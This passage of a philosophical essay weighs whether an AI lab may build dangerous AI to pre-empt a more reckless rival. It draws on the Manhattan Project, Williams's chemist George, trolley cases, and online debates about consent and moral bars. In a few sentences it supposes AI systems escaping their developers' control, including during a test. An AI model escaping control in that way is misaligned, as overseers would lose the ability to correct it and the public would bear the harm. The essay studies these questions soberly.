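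Rotblat was then at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the bomb was being designed. In March, by his account, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had shocked him by saying over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Near the end of the year, the British physicist James Chadwick told him that the Germans had given up their bomb project. That removed the only reason Rotblat had accepted for building the bomb, so he asked to leave, and he left before the new year. American security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviets. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

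Rotblat's essay also describes why other scientists stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and these scientists thought the debate about using it could wait until they knew. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some worried about their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let other people decide how their work would be used.

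In September 1944, two months before the discovery at Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill had already agreed that the bomb might be used against Japan "after mature consideration". Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. In August, the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing more than 100,000 people. Japan's own atomic research had never come close to producing a weapon.

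Many people have defended the bombing by arguing that it ended the war sooner and avoided an invasion. Even if they are right, that argument differs from the one that started the project, since nobody in 1940 had proposed building the bomb in case it proved useful against Japan.

A project's purpose can easily change partway through because the new purpose has to justify only the remaining cost, not the whole cost. By late 1944 the factories had been built and the government had spent much of the eventual $2 billion, so an aim that would never have justified starting was enough to justify continuing. An AI lab is in the same position once it has trained a system to hold off a rival. If the rival drops out, the most expensive work is already done and the system can still earn a great deal of money. The lab should therefore be able to say whether it has a good reason to continue and whether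 it would have started for that reason.

The failure to stop the project doesn't prove that starting it was wrong. But anyone deciding whether to start such a project should consider the chance that it will continue after its purpose is gone, or help others build the same thing. The Allies began their project because they feared a German bomb, which never existed, and their work sped up the Soviet one. Klaus Fuchs, another physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was largely a copy of the American one.

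### The precedent in arguments about AI

People who want a national AI effort often treat the Manhattan Project as a model. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to reach artificial general intelligence first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued against this, partly because rival states would see such a project coming and might sabotage it. This dispute is mainly about whether the United States could win, and less about whether the original project was a good example to follow.

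William Saunders, who spent three years at OpenAI working on how to control systems more capable than their makers, worries about the second question. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he imagines himself as a physicist in the 1940s who joins the project to stop Hitler and then watches the bombs fall on Japan. He hopes he would have resigned like Rotblat or signed Szilard's petition, which asked that Japan first be offered terms of surrender but never reached President Truman. Since he can't be sure, he looks for rules that would protect someone whose judgement had gone wrong.

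Two of Saunders's eight principles resemble the lessons of 1944. One is to "maintain accurate race intelligence", which means checking that there really is a rival. He warns against racing one's own shadow, and thinks the Allies could perhaps have learned sooner that Hitler was not close to a bomb. He adds a point that has no real parallel in the war. A competitor just behind the leader may have got there by copying it, and so may be unable to overtake. The leader's own progress would then be sustaining the threat it is racing against.

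The other is to have an exit strategy: a developer should write down in advance the conditions under which it would stop racing, such as a comfortable lead or a change in the rival that makes its victory less alarming. Saunders doesn't expect an AI company to send its staff home, but he thinks it could realistically stop making its models more capable and work on making them more reliable. Writing the conditions down early is sensible because the reasons for carrying on will seem much stronger later, but it only helps if someone other than the developer can enforce them.

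Saunders also asks for strong evidence that the benefits to others outweigh the risks imposed on them. He says a benefit 1.1 times the risk isn't enough, while ten times might be. In the example above, if the rival is certain to build and certain to be displaced, the careful lab removes a 20 per cent risk and imposes a 5 per cent one, a ratio of four to one. If displacement is only half likely, the ratio falls to about two to one. Saunders gives no exact threshold, but a lab that thinks itself four times as safe as its rival is still well short of the tenfold benefit he says might be enough.

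Many of the scientists who could have built a German bomb had fled to Britain and America. Applying his principle about alternatives to the war, Saunders wonders whether the United States might have recruited everyone capable of building the bomb and then not built it. This was probably too much to expect of people who couldn't know what was happening inside Germany in 1942. The idea is more practical for an AI lab, because hiring a rival's best researchers to work on safety would weaken the rival without adding another dangerous system.

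### Where the comparison fails

An atomic bomb is dangerous mainly if somebody decides to drop it. That is why Frisch and Peierls could recommend building a weapon they hoped nobody would use. An AI system might escape its developers' control without anyone deciding to attack, so a careful lab can't assume it is safe to keep one as a deterrent.

The Manhattan Project did run one risk of this kind. Some of its scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end all life on Earth, but they did the calculations and concluded it would not. Saunders accepts the test given that evidence, but says even a one in a thousand chance would probably have been too high. A reader of his essay objects that the physicist Enrico Fermi and others were still rechecking the calculations up to the day of the test. Either way, the scientists had a theory that let them calculate the danger.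 Saunders doubts anyone has such a theory for AI, and he thinks developers will have to face decisions like this repeatedly as their systems improve.

The rivals are different too. The Allies were at war with a regime that was murdering millions of people, and hardly anyone doubted that a German bomb would be worse than an American one. Saunders thinks some Western labs would handle dangerous AI more responsibly than others, but he is unsure how large the difference is. A lab that pre-empts a company much like itself has a weaker case than the physicists had in 1940, though it may have far better evidence of what its rival is doing, because AI companies sell their systems to the public and competitors can test them.

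Good evidence of a race makes it harder to know when to stop. The Allies had one rival that mattered, Germany, and a few boxes of papers in Strasbourg showed that it had dropped out. An AI lab may have half a dozen rivals. If one gives up, another is usually close behind, so a lab that promises to stop when no careless competitor remains may never have to keep its promise. Rotblat had named the Germans as his reason for working on the bomb, so he could leave when they gave up. A lab that wants others to be able to test its reason in the same way has to say which rival it is trying to stop and what it would do if that rival gave up.

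## Taking the weapons job so that a keener person does not

The Allies had to guess whether Germany would build a bomb, but in a case the British philosopher Bernard Williams invented for *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), the result of refusing is known. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. Poor health limits the jobs he can do, and his wife has to support the family, which is bad for their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but the laboratory will carry on whatever George does, and he knows that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will push the research along faster. That worry is partly why he wants George to have the job.

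This is the pre-emption argument applied to one person's career. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, would tell George to accept the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams thinks this answer is wrong.

### What George would give up

Williams starts from the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. Utilitarianism is incompatible with this idea because it holds people just as responsible for what they fail to prevent. George's opposition to these weapons is also a commitment, one of the things his life is about, and not just a taste. Yet utilitarianism requires him to treat it as one satisfaction among many and drop it when the total favors taking the job, and that total depends partly on how zealous somebody else is. Williams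 calls this demand an attack on George's integrity, in the most literal sense.

Williams thinks George's feelings matter because they express George's belief that the work is wrong. His point is not that George would feel guilty, since a consistent utilitarian would regard such guilt as a mistake and give it little or no weight.

Integrity isn't always decisive. In Williams's companion case, a traveller called Jim comes upon a captain who is about to have twenty villagers shot. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself, and the villagers beg Jim to accept. Williams thinks Jim probably should. He doesn't fully explain the difference between the cases, but he suggests it may matter that the villagers are present, while other possible victims are hypothetical, in the future or elsewhere. It must also matter that the man Jim shoots would have died anyway.

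The careful lab's stakes are as large as Jim's, or much larger, but its possible victims are mostly as remote as George's. If catastrophe were nearly certain and only the lab could prevent it, a founder who refused in order to keep his hands clean would be hard to admire. Williams's argument is also of limited use to the lab's critics. It explains why George may refuse the job, and it would support an engineer who turned down a careful lab on principle. But it doesn't explain what the victims could complain of if George accepted, since the keener chemist's work would kill people just the same without betraying any commitment against chemical weapons.

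George is also better placed than a careful AI lab to displace a rival, because the weapons laboratory has only one vacancy and the other man can't fill it if George does. Founding a careful AI lab is more like opening a second weapons laboratory in the hope that the first will lose its funding.

### "If I don't do it, somebody else will"

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover defended the consequentialist side in a 1975 article, summarised in Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021). Glover thinks an act isn't wrong if it really makes no difference to what happens, but he also thinks people are too quick to say that their acts make no difference. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where each person has a plate of a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bean from each plate. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers lose their lunch,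 and Glover holds each bandit responsible for as much harm as stealing one whole lunch. In the same way, a company that joins a crowded AI race can't call its contribution harmless just because it is too small to measure.

On this view, George should work out what would change if he took the job, including what the other chemist would do next. Suppose the other chemist, who is keener, would do ten units of weapons research a year and George would do six. George's acceptance then prevents four units if the other chemist leaves the field. But if there is more than a 40 per cent chance that he finds another weapons job that would otherwise have stayed empty, George's acceptance increases the expected amount of research. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, applies similar reasoning to people who take lucrative but morally controversial jobs to give money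 away, and considers objections based on harm and on integrity.

Arms dealers use the same excuse as the older chemist, and most people find it lame. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, explains why, even though he agrees with consequentialists that we should care about other people's wrongs as much as our own. An arms dealer can justify his sales by the sales they prevent only if he makes them for that purpose, and most dealers plainly don't. Even a dealer with that motive must answer for the sales he has added, because preventing his competitors' sales may justify his own but doesn't cancel them out.

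Gardner's condition about motive is open to doubt. Kamm allows even a driver with a murderous motive to turn his trolley, and an AI lab that displaced a dangerous rival out of greed would make people just as safe as one that did it for good reasons. But motive is good evidence of what the lab will do later. A lab that builds mainly for the money will probably keep building if its rival gives up, and people will then bear the risk without the benefit that was supposed to justify it.

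### A villain who hasn't acted yet

George and the lab both act on a prediction about what somebody else will choose. We would do the same if we gave in to a villain who threatened to bring a ceiling down on five people unless we gassed one. Thomson, who imagines this case, forbids the gassing because the ceiling is still sound, so nothing threatens the five yet, and because gassing someone doesn't redirect the villain. If he has already started a trolley towards the five, we may turn it, because it is already moving and will kill someone whatever we do.

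It may seem odd to make so much of "yet". A ceiling that is about to collapse from rot hasn't fallen either, and Thomson counts it as a threat. If the villain is as certain to bring down his ceiling as rot is, the people under it are in just as much danger. McMahan (2010), in *Responsibility, Permissibility, and Vicarious Agency*, gives a reason to treat natural and human threats alike. He imagines that Jim knows the twenty will die unless he kills one, but doesn't know whether the danger comes from a person or from nature. McMahan argues that if Jim may shoot when the cause is natural, he may also shoot when the cause is a captain, since nobody thinks it more important to save people from natural harms than from equal harms that somebody inflicts.

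McMahan seems right about this, so a sufficiently predictable choice can count as a threat already on its way. That doesn't help the careful lab much, because Thomson also forbids the lethal fumes under the rotten ceiling, since the fumes are still a different threat from the ceiling. The villain's freedom matters for practical reasons. Unlike the rot, he may be bluffing or change his mind, and we may be able to talk to him or have him arrested.

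A rival's recklessness counts in the careful lab's favour only because of the people it would endanger, not because the rival would be acting worse than the lab. This follows from Thomson's argument about a villain who will kill five people unless we kill one. She agrees that if we refuse, he will do something worse than we would have done by giving in, but she denies that this gives us permission to kill. Killing five people is worse than killing one, but our alternatives are to kill one person or to let the villain kill five. If saving five lives isn't enough to justify the killing, she says, it can't help that we would also be improving the villain's moral record.

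A lab also can't easily hand over its responsibility by saying that competition forced it to build. Kamm once argued that the captain takes on all the blame for the killing when he proposes the deal, and that this makes it more permissible for Jim to shoot. McMahan replies that the offer gives Jim no reason he would lack if he had learned the captain's intentions from a brain scanner. He suspects that many appeals to someone else's responsibility are made in bad faith. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, some people were reluctant to do what they believed would seriously harm a stranger, but went ahead once the experimenter said he would be responsible.

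### A plan, a training run and a running system

A rival's system may be anywhere between the villain's ceiling and his trolley, and it is closer to the ceiling while the rival has only a plan. The company still has to raise the money, train a system that works and decide to run it. It could fail early, as the German bomb programme did, never getting past the first of its own steps. If each of the company's three steps has a 70 per cent chance of happening once the one before it has, the chance of all three is only about 34 per cent. In the earlier example of two labs, building would then lower the total risk if it were certain to displace the rival, but raise it if the chance of displacement were only 50 per cent.

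Once training is under way, the rival is less likely to stop, because it has already paid much of the cost. Somebody still has to choose to release the system, though it might do harm before then, for example by escaping during a test. The closest comparison is a trolley whose driver could brake but says he won't. The people on the track are clearly under threat, and a bystander with a switch may surely turn the trolley without waiting to see whether the driver relents. The careful lab has no such switch at this stage, because starting its own training run doesn't stop the rival's.

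A deployed system is clearly an existing threat, but it is too late to prevent the rival from building it. The careful lab can try to win over the system's users. This may help if the danger grows with use, but not if one bad user or one escape is enough to cause the harm. The lab can also build a system to defend people against the rival's. If that system is dangerous too, the lab is using one threat to stop another, as President Irving does when he bombs Worcester to save New York.

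A lab can pre-empt a rival most easily while the rival has only a plan, but that is also when there is least reason to say that a threat already exists. Once a threat plainly exists, the lab is too late to build the dangerous AI first.

The lab might answer that nobody should have to watch a villain pull the lever before doing anything about him. That's true, but it supports acting early against the villain, by tackling him or moving the five out of the room, rather than gassing a third party. For a rival lab with only a plan, the equivalents would be regulating it or hiring the people it needs, which are also most likely to work before it has spent its money.

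### A rival who hurries because the careful lab does

The zealous chemist will work at the same pace whatever George decides, but a rival lab may speed up because the careful lab has entered the race. If it does, the careful lab will have caused part of the danger it was trying to prevent.

The careful lab could say that the rival hurried of its own free will. Williams gives this some support when he says that, if Jim refused, the captain would be lying to say that Jim had left him no alternative. Criminal law goes further. Blomberg describes a man who wants an enemy dead and truthfully tells a third person that the enemy murdered that person's loved one. As the man expects, the third person kills the enemy. Under what Anglo-American lawyers call the autonomy doctrine, the killer's free and intentional act breaks the moral connection between the killing and the man who told him, so the law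 would not punish that man.

Most people would not think him innocent, though, and Gardner can explain why. When a client pays a hitman, the death is a straightforward consequence of the payment, and the hitman is no less guilty for that. The hitman is the killer, and the client is an accomplice, someone who makes a difference through what another person does. A lab that regrets its rival's haste is less guilty than a client who wants somebody dead. But if the lab could foresee that haste, it is still responsible for its part in causing it.

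The lab is also inconsistent about the rival's behaviour. It treats that behaviour as fixed, like the path of a trolley, when explaining why it must build, but as a free choice for which only the rival is responsible when critics complain that the lab has sped up the race. The lab can hold that the rival's choices are both predictable and free, but then it has to predict the choices it provokes as well. If the rival reacts to what the lab does, the rival might have gone more slowly had the lab stayed out.

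The effect needn't be large to matter. In the example with a 20 per cent risk from the rival and an even chance of displacing it, building cut the total risk to 14.5 per cent. If the race makes the rival careless enough to raise the risk from its system to 32 per cent, the total becomes 20.2 per cent, and the careful lab has made things slightly worse. Glover's consequentialism doesn't justify this either. He warns about "spirals", in which an act that seems to make no difference sets off further effects that do. Experiments on racing can help to measure how strongly competitors react to one another.

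### The guard who is 90 per cent as brutal

In 2026 George's question came up in an argument within the AI safety movement. Some of its members want to help the least irresponsible companies win the race, while others want governments to pause or ban the research. The American blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Deontological Bars?*, reported that each side worried the other was breaking a "deontological bar", his term for a firm rule that limits what people may do even to achieve good results. Those who favoured a pause asked whether it could be right to support a company whose product had an 80 per cent chance of causing disaster because a competitor's had a 90 per cent chance. Alexander compared this with a Twitter poll on whether people would become concentration camp guards if they expected to get away with being only 90 per cent as brutal as their average colleague.

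The guard's case is weak on the figures alone. He prevents 100 units of brutality and commits 90 himself, a ratio of about 1.1 to one, which Saunders considers too low. Many people would still refuse if they had to commit only 50 units to prevent 100, so they can't be objecting only to the ratio.

Alexander tries to explain where such bars come from, using assassination as his example. People who are sure that killing a bad leader would do good are often wrong, and far more people think they can predict such things than can. Everyone is safer if even the few good forecasters hold back. (The same could be said of labs, since more of them believe they are the careful one than can be right.) Alexander considers the rule that we should act only as we would want everyone to act, but Ukraine would then have to abolish its army. He then tries "Don't be the first person to defect from a generally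 functioning norm." Under this rule, Ukraine can keep its army because other countries have armies, but a country in a world without armies would be wrong to arm itself, "forcing everyone else to catch up".

But that rule would let him publish misinformation on his blog, since no working norm prevents bloggers from doing so. His final version allows people to break a good rule only when it has failed in a way that lets an enemy take advantage of them for following it. Other bloggers' misinformation doesn't doom him to lose, so he still isn't allowed to publish his own. He admits he can't say how much a person would have to be losing before the exception applied.

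Alexander concludes that neither side is breaking its rule. There are so many AI companies, with tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars invested, that any norm against supporting them is already thoroughly broken. No group seems to be withholding support from the least responsible companies on condition that others do the same, so people who back the most responsible ones aren't betraying anyone who held back. But Alexander notices that the same reasoning would let someone take the job of the slightly less brutal guard. He thinks that ruling this out would require people to act as if everyone obeyed the rule while knowing that they don't, and then Ukraine would have to disarm after all.

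His final version may work better here than he acknowledges. A guard who turns down the job isn't left defenceless, because the other guards' brutality falls on the prisoners. Like the blogger, he can't claim an exception. Ukraine, by contrast, would lose its independence without an army. The careful lab says it is like Ukraine, because if it stands aside, a reckless rival will endanger everyone, including the lab's own staff. The comparison holds only if building AI protects people as an army does. An army can stop an invasion, but a second AI system may leave the first one running.

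The test also depends on when a company started. One that joins a race between ten others can say that the norm had already failed, but one of the first companies can't, if a working norm ever existed. By Alexander's own account of the country that arms first, an early company may have done wrong by starting, even if its newest competitor does nothing wrong by joining.

### A bar that depends on what the lab believes

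*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong, argues that both sides overlooked what the actor believes. The supposed bar on helping AI companies applies only to companies likely to do terrible harm, and the reply holds that it binds only people who believe the company is likely to do such harm. Someone who repeats a falsehood he believes isn't lying, and a guest who accidentally drops a glass hasn't broken a rule against smashing things on purpose. A bar that ignored people's beliefs, the reply says, would really be a form of consequentialism. A critic who thinks an engineer has misjudged the danger should tell him so instead of accusing him of breaking a rule.

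Readers objected that rules are useful because they coordinate people who disagree. One thought "thou shalt not kill" would be worthless for this purpose if everyone could add their own exceptions. The author answered that the rule already has such limits. People who drive cars risk killing somebody, but they don't think they are breaking the rule, because they take "kill" to mean something closer to murder.

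The author is right that many rules mention intention or belief. But intending a harm is different from knowingly risking one, and the careful lab does only the second. For risks, we usually ask what a person should have believed as well as what he did believe. A driver who never has his brakes checked can't defend himself by saying he thought they worked. Without a requirement like this, a lab could escape the bar by deliberately not finding out how dangerous its system was.

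A prohibition that depended only on whether a company believes the technology could kill a great many people would also stop the wrong company. It would apply to the careful lab, which builds to pre-empt others because it holds that belief, while a rival that sincerely thought the danger was science fiction could continue.

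## Operating on a patient who has not agreed

The workman on the side track dies so that five other people can live, and he gains nothing. A catastrophic AI system could kill everyone, so if the careful lab lowers the total risk by building its own system, it may lower the risk for each person. Nobody then seems to be in the workman's position. The lab looks more like a surgeon performing a dangerous operation on a dying patient, although a surgeon would normally ask the patient first.

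### The surgeon and Bob

In 2025 Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, debated on the forum whether a company such as Anthropic could ever be right to build AI that might cause human extinction. Nanda defended the general claim that some plan of this kind could be justified, though he wasn't defending everything Anthropic had done. For example, a company might become prominent and then use its influence to win good regulation. Pace thought every company in the field was doing something gravely wrong.

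Pace agrees that results are what matter in the end, but he thinks people get better results by keeping to firm rules, because nobody can work out all the consequences of an act. His starting example is murder. If an assassin is about to kill two people and offers to spare one if you kill the other, Pace says the state should still prosecute you if you accept. He thinks the rule against building a doomsday machine is just as simple.

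Nanda replied that murder is a poor comparison because if you don't murder someone, he goes on living, whereas if a lab doesn't build dangerous AI, somebody else may build it and everyone may die anyway. Pace answered that even if several people are planning to murder a man called Bob, you aren't entitled to try to murder him yourself in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed.

Nanda then gave the example of a surgeon, who may perform an operation that could kill a patient with a deadly illness because it lowers his overall chance of dying, even though it adds a new risk. Pace said this left out the patient's agreement. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on someone without asking does wrong even if the odds are good, and if the patient dies, his family can sue.

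The example of Bob is a little unfair to the lab, because anyone who tries to murder Bob wants him dead, and the lab doesn't want anybody dead. Pace also doesn't say whether your attempt would stop the others. If it wouldn't, Bob has one more enemy. To make the case more like displacement, suppose that Bob's enemies have given him a drink that kills nine people in ten, and all you can do is swap it for one that kills one in ten. Swapping the drinks seems right if you can't warn him. So a good part of our reaction to Pace's example comes from the murderer's intention and from the thought that you could warn Bob.

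Kamm's Principle of Secondary Permissibility helps to explain why the swap seems right. Kamm thinks a bystander may not topple a man from a bridge to stop a trolley, even if this would only paralyse his legs. But she thinks the bystander may turn the trolley onto the same man, killing him. If the bystander is about to do that and then gets the chance to topple him instead, the bystander may take it, because paralysis is better for him than death. The principle doesn't strictly cover the careful lab, which replaces something its rival would do, not something it would permissibly have done itself. Still, the lab can say that the people who bear the new danger are the same people it spares from a greater one.

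### Better odds for everyone beforehand

Thomson once tried to justify turning the trolley, even in the ordinary case, by showing that everyone had stood to gain. As Pincione explains in *On the relative stringency of negative and positive moral duties* (1995), she proposed this in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), well before she changed her mind about the bystander. Suppose six workmen know that five of them will work on one track and one on the other, but not who will go where. If a passer-by would turn a runaway trolley away from the five, each man has a one in six chance of dying. If he wouldn't, each has a five in six chance. So before the men know their tracks, all six are better off if he would turn it. Philosophers call this an *ex ante* advantage, from the Latin for "beforehand".

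Thomson adds that nothing else may outweigh the advantage, such as a contract to work alone or a special dread of dying in a certain way. She needs this condition because people who didn't know which of them would fall ill might also have better odds of survival if surgeons cut up the healthy for organs. She answers that organ failure after a long illness leaves time to put one's affairs in order, and that dying because someone seized you in an examining room is markedly worse. According to *The Trolley Problem as a Problem for Libertarians* (Pincione, 2007), she also points out that how people live affects their health, so illness isn't random in the way the men's places on the track are.

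Pincione objects that this is circular. Thomson needs to explain why killing the young man for his organs is worse than turning the trolley, and she relies on our feeling that he would die in a worse way. Pincione argues that if we set such feelings aside and count only the odds, the bystander has a duty to turn the trolley, whereas Thomson thought the bystander was free to leave the switch alone. In his later article, Pincione keeps the *ex ante* advantage but adds a condition, taken from Kamm, about how the death comes about.

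It is also hard to say which earlier time counts. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* raises this problem and adds that there may well have been a time when it was in everyone's interest for you to throw a bystander under a trolley. Six people who didn't know which of them would be standing on the footbridge would each have a better chance of surviving if someone was going to push. If the argument permits the push, it permits an act that seems so wrong to many people that it leads them to believe in constraints.

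Kamm's criticism is harder to answer, because in her case the death comes from turning a trolley. The case is a variant of her life-support case, with an empty road in place of the machine. A trolley is heading towards eight people, and we can turn it onto a track where it will hit one person or onto the road, where it will block the only route by which we could rescue five others from a separate danger. Before the fourteen people knew their places, each would have had a one in fourteen chance of dying if we were going to hit the one, and a five in fourteen chance if we were going to block the road. Kamm still thinks we should block the road. If she is right, giving everyone better odds isn't enough to justify hitting the one.

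The workmen's shared advantage also disappears once they take their places. The man on the side track is then safe unless the bystander acts, and it is little comfort to him that he would have liked the odds before he knew his place. The careful lab has a better case than the bystander in this respect. In the earlier example, where its system carries a 5 per cent risk and its rival's 20 per cent, certain displacement makes every actual person safer, even when everyone knows who and where they are.

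Some people might still die who would otherwise have lived. If the two dangers are independent, there is a 4 per cent chance that the careful lab's system kills everyone when the rival's would have been harmless. Similarly, some patients who die in surgery would have recovered without it. We don't usually blame the surgeon if the patient had agreed to the operation and it was a good bet for him.

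### Patients with different amounts to lose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the same comparison for a different purpose in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He likens developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The condition is ordinary mortality. Disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day, and he suggests that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

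His simplest calculation assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everyone. The launch raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40,

which is true as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

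A group's average can rise while some of its members lose. Suppose that superintelligence would give everyone 20 extra years, with a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone at the launch. An old woman has 5 years left and a young man has 60, so their average is 32.5. With the launch, the old woman can expect 70 per cent of 25 years, or 17.5 years. The young man can expect 70 per cent of 80 years, or 56 years, which is four fewer than he had. Their average rises to 36.75. Someone who didn't know which of the two she was would choose the launch, but the young man does know, and he would do better to refuse it.

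Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict here. He thinks that, other things being equal, the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. The risks that a careful lab removes may be spread just as unevenly. If the most likely disaster from the rival's system were a long blackout, a village without electricity might be safer with the rival.

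In a footnote, Bostrom lets *x* stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch would kill, which raises a further problem. A reader on LessWrong imagined giving 3 per cent of people 1,400 years each by killing the other 97 per cent. The average would be 42 years, the same as with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. The simple model would count both as improvements, though nearly everyone would find the first monstrous. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance.

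That is a fair defence of the model, but it also limits how far a lab can rely on the surgery comparison. A deal that kills 97 per cent of people to benefit the rest is like killing patients for their organs, while a gamble with everyone's life is at least something like an operation. The two can look the same when measured by life expectancy, so a lab that wants to compare itself to a surgeon has to show that the people who bear the risk also stand to gain.

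### Patients who say no

Suppose everyone does stand to gain. An adult patient who understands his situation may still refuse an operation, even one that would probably save his life, and the surgeon has to accept this. Thomson's account doesn't explain why. According to Pincione, she uses "advantage" to mean what is good for a person, regardless of what he wants or prefers, so an operation can be to a patient's advantage even if he has refused it.

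Doctors may operate without consent if the patient is unconscious and treatment can't wait. That exception doesn't cover a lab building dangerous AI to displace a rival's, because the public can answer and the lab has years in which to ask.

Refusal isn't always decisive, though. Kamm imagines five people dying near a rich man who won't give five dollars to save them. She thinks a passer-by may take the money from his wallet, because the rich man has a duty to help and the cost to him is tiny. A lab can't justify imposing a one in twenty chance of death this way, because that risk isn't tiny.

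The lab has a better reply. A patient who declines surgery affects mainly himself, but no individual can opt out of living in a world with dangerous AI. If the lab is right about its rival, anyone who vetoed its system would leave everyone else with the rival's more dangerous one. Requiring everyone's consent would therefore be unreasonable, and people usually settle shared risks like this through governments.

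Nanda used the COVID-19 vaccines as an example of such a risk. He said that giving as many people as possible a first dose before anyone had a second may have made resistant strains more likely to spread, but that the benefits clearly outweighed this. He expected the objection that voters choose governments and nobody elected Anthropic, and replied that private vaccine makers took part too. But the vaccine makers supplied programmes that governments ran and regulators oversaw, so they didn't decide by themselves to expose whole populations to the risk. A lab that builds on its own judgement has no government or regulator in that role.

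Mikhail Samin, who campaigns against the AI race, made a stricter demand for consent. Nanda had cited Allied soldiers killing German soldiers in the Second World War as a case where extreme conditions justified breaking an ordinary prohibition. Samin answered that people who join a Nazi army lose their normal protection against being killed. Many people, he said, aren't even customers of the AI companies and have done nothing to lose that protection, so nobody may risk killing them without their consent. Nanda objected that some German soldiers were conscripts acting out of fear. Samin agreed that people may defend themselves even against innocent attackers, but replied that the public isn't attacking anyone.

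Samin is right that self-defence gives the lab no excuse for endangering the public, but his principle is too strict as a general rule. Every motorist puts some pedestrians at risk without asking them, and the workman on the side track has also done nothing to lose his protection. Another participant in the debate doubted that protection is something each person has or loses. He thought killing a mass murderer awaiting trial is worse than killing an innocent civilian as a side effect of stopping a fighter.

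Kamm's example of a neutral country seems closer to what Samin has in mind. An enemy missile is about to kill a hundred civilians, and their government can save them only by redirecting it to a neutral country, where it would kill twenty. Kamm thinks the government may not do this, although the numbers are similar to those in the trolley case. Someone who has never used a chatbot may feel equally uninvolved in the AI race. But the missile would not threaten the neutral country unless the government redirected it, whereas the rival's system would threaten this person anyway. If the careful lab does make her safer, it isn't sacrificing her for others. She can still object that the company had no authority to make that decision about her life.

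### Asking to be shut down

Pace did describe two kinds of company that he might almost accept. The first would announce loudly that it was building a potential doomsday machine, that the public should shut down the whole industry, and that otherwise it would carry on and try to improve the outcome. It would also spend serious money on lobbying and advertising to get itself shut down. The second would never develop or release leading-edge AI, would have its employees promise not to do so elsewhere, and would use its work to teach the public about the danger. Pace at first called such companies possibly acceptable, then changed this to "only morally murky". He didn't think any existing company resembled either.

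Nanda took this to mean that they agreed after all. If a good enough reason could justify building, they were only arguing about how good it had to be. Another participant thought he had misunderstood, and that a company making the announcement is doing something more like asking for consent than offering a better reason. It tells society what it is doing and asks society to stop it, and if society lets it continue, that is a kind of agreement. Nanda found this much more reasonable, though he doubted that what governments do reflects the informed will of the people. A further participant warned him not to conclude that a company may build a doomsday machine as long as it asks first. This participant cared about the principle that people shouldn't trust their own calculations when the result favors crossing a moral line.

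Silence is a weak form of consent. A surgeon can't get consent by announcing in the waiting room that he will operate on anyone who doesn't stop him. His patients have to understand what he proposes and have an easy way to refuse, and the public has no easy way to close a rich industry. The company's announcement seems more valuable for another reason. If the campaign succeeds, the rival closes too, so a company that sincerely works for this is trying to make its own dangerous system unnecessary. If the campaign fails, that company has a much better claim to be building as a last resort.

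Nanda's comparison with nuclear weapons supports the same conclusion. He thinks it is terrible that countries have them, and he wants those countries to promise never to use them first and to disarm together. But he doesn't want one country to disarm alone and leave itself at the mercy of the others, which he suspected Pace's rule would require. Pace wasn't sure. He said it might be right to disarm alone if nuclear winter seriously threatened human survival, and that at the very least a nuclear power should campaign openly for everyone to disarm. Like the example of Ukraine's army, the comparison supports a lab's decision to keep building only if the lab's system restrains its rival.

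### If nobody builds

A 5 per cent chance of catastrophe leaves a patient better off if they would otherwise have faced 20 per cent, but worse off if they weren't ill. Pace thinks the labs' defenders have assumed that the patient is ill, meaning that AGI is coming anyway. He argued that nobody would build AGI in the next decade or two if the world's governments banned training runs above a certain size. He compared people who take its arrival for granted to a general who says that war is inevitable and that the only question is how quickly it will end. A general who thinks this way would never take responsibility for starting a war.

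Nanda doesn't think catastrophe is inevitable. He said a company would be highly reckless to continue if it alone could cause extinction, because it could bring the risk to zero by stopping. Anthropic can't eliminate the risk that way, since other companies would continue. He therefore wants it to do whatever lowers the risk most, which might mean building AI.

Each company can truthfully say this about itself, but it isn't true of all of them together. Suppose three labs lead the field and each would stop if the other two did. None of them can remove the danger alone, but they could remove much of it by agreeing to stop. They are like three surgeons who each insist on operating because the other two are clumsier, when the patient would be well if none of them operated. He has good reason to prefer the most skilful surgeon, but better reason to refuse all three.

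The effect of labs leaving is partly an empirical question. Nanda doubted that other labs would slow down much if Anthropic stopped. Pace thought that if a company gave up a business worth billions because it feared causing extinction, many people would take the danger more seriously, including its competitors' employees. Another participant guessed that AGI would arrive five to ten years later if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, because most other developers were following their lead or pursuing dead ends. Nobody in the debate had strong evidence for these estimates.

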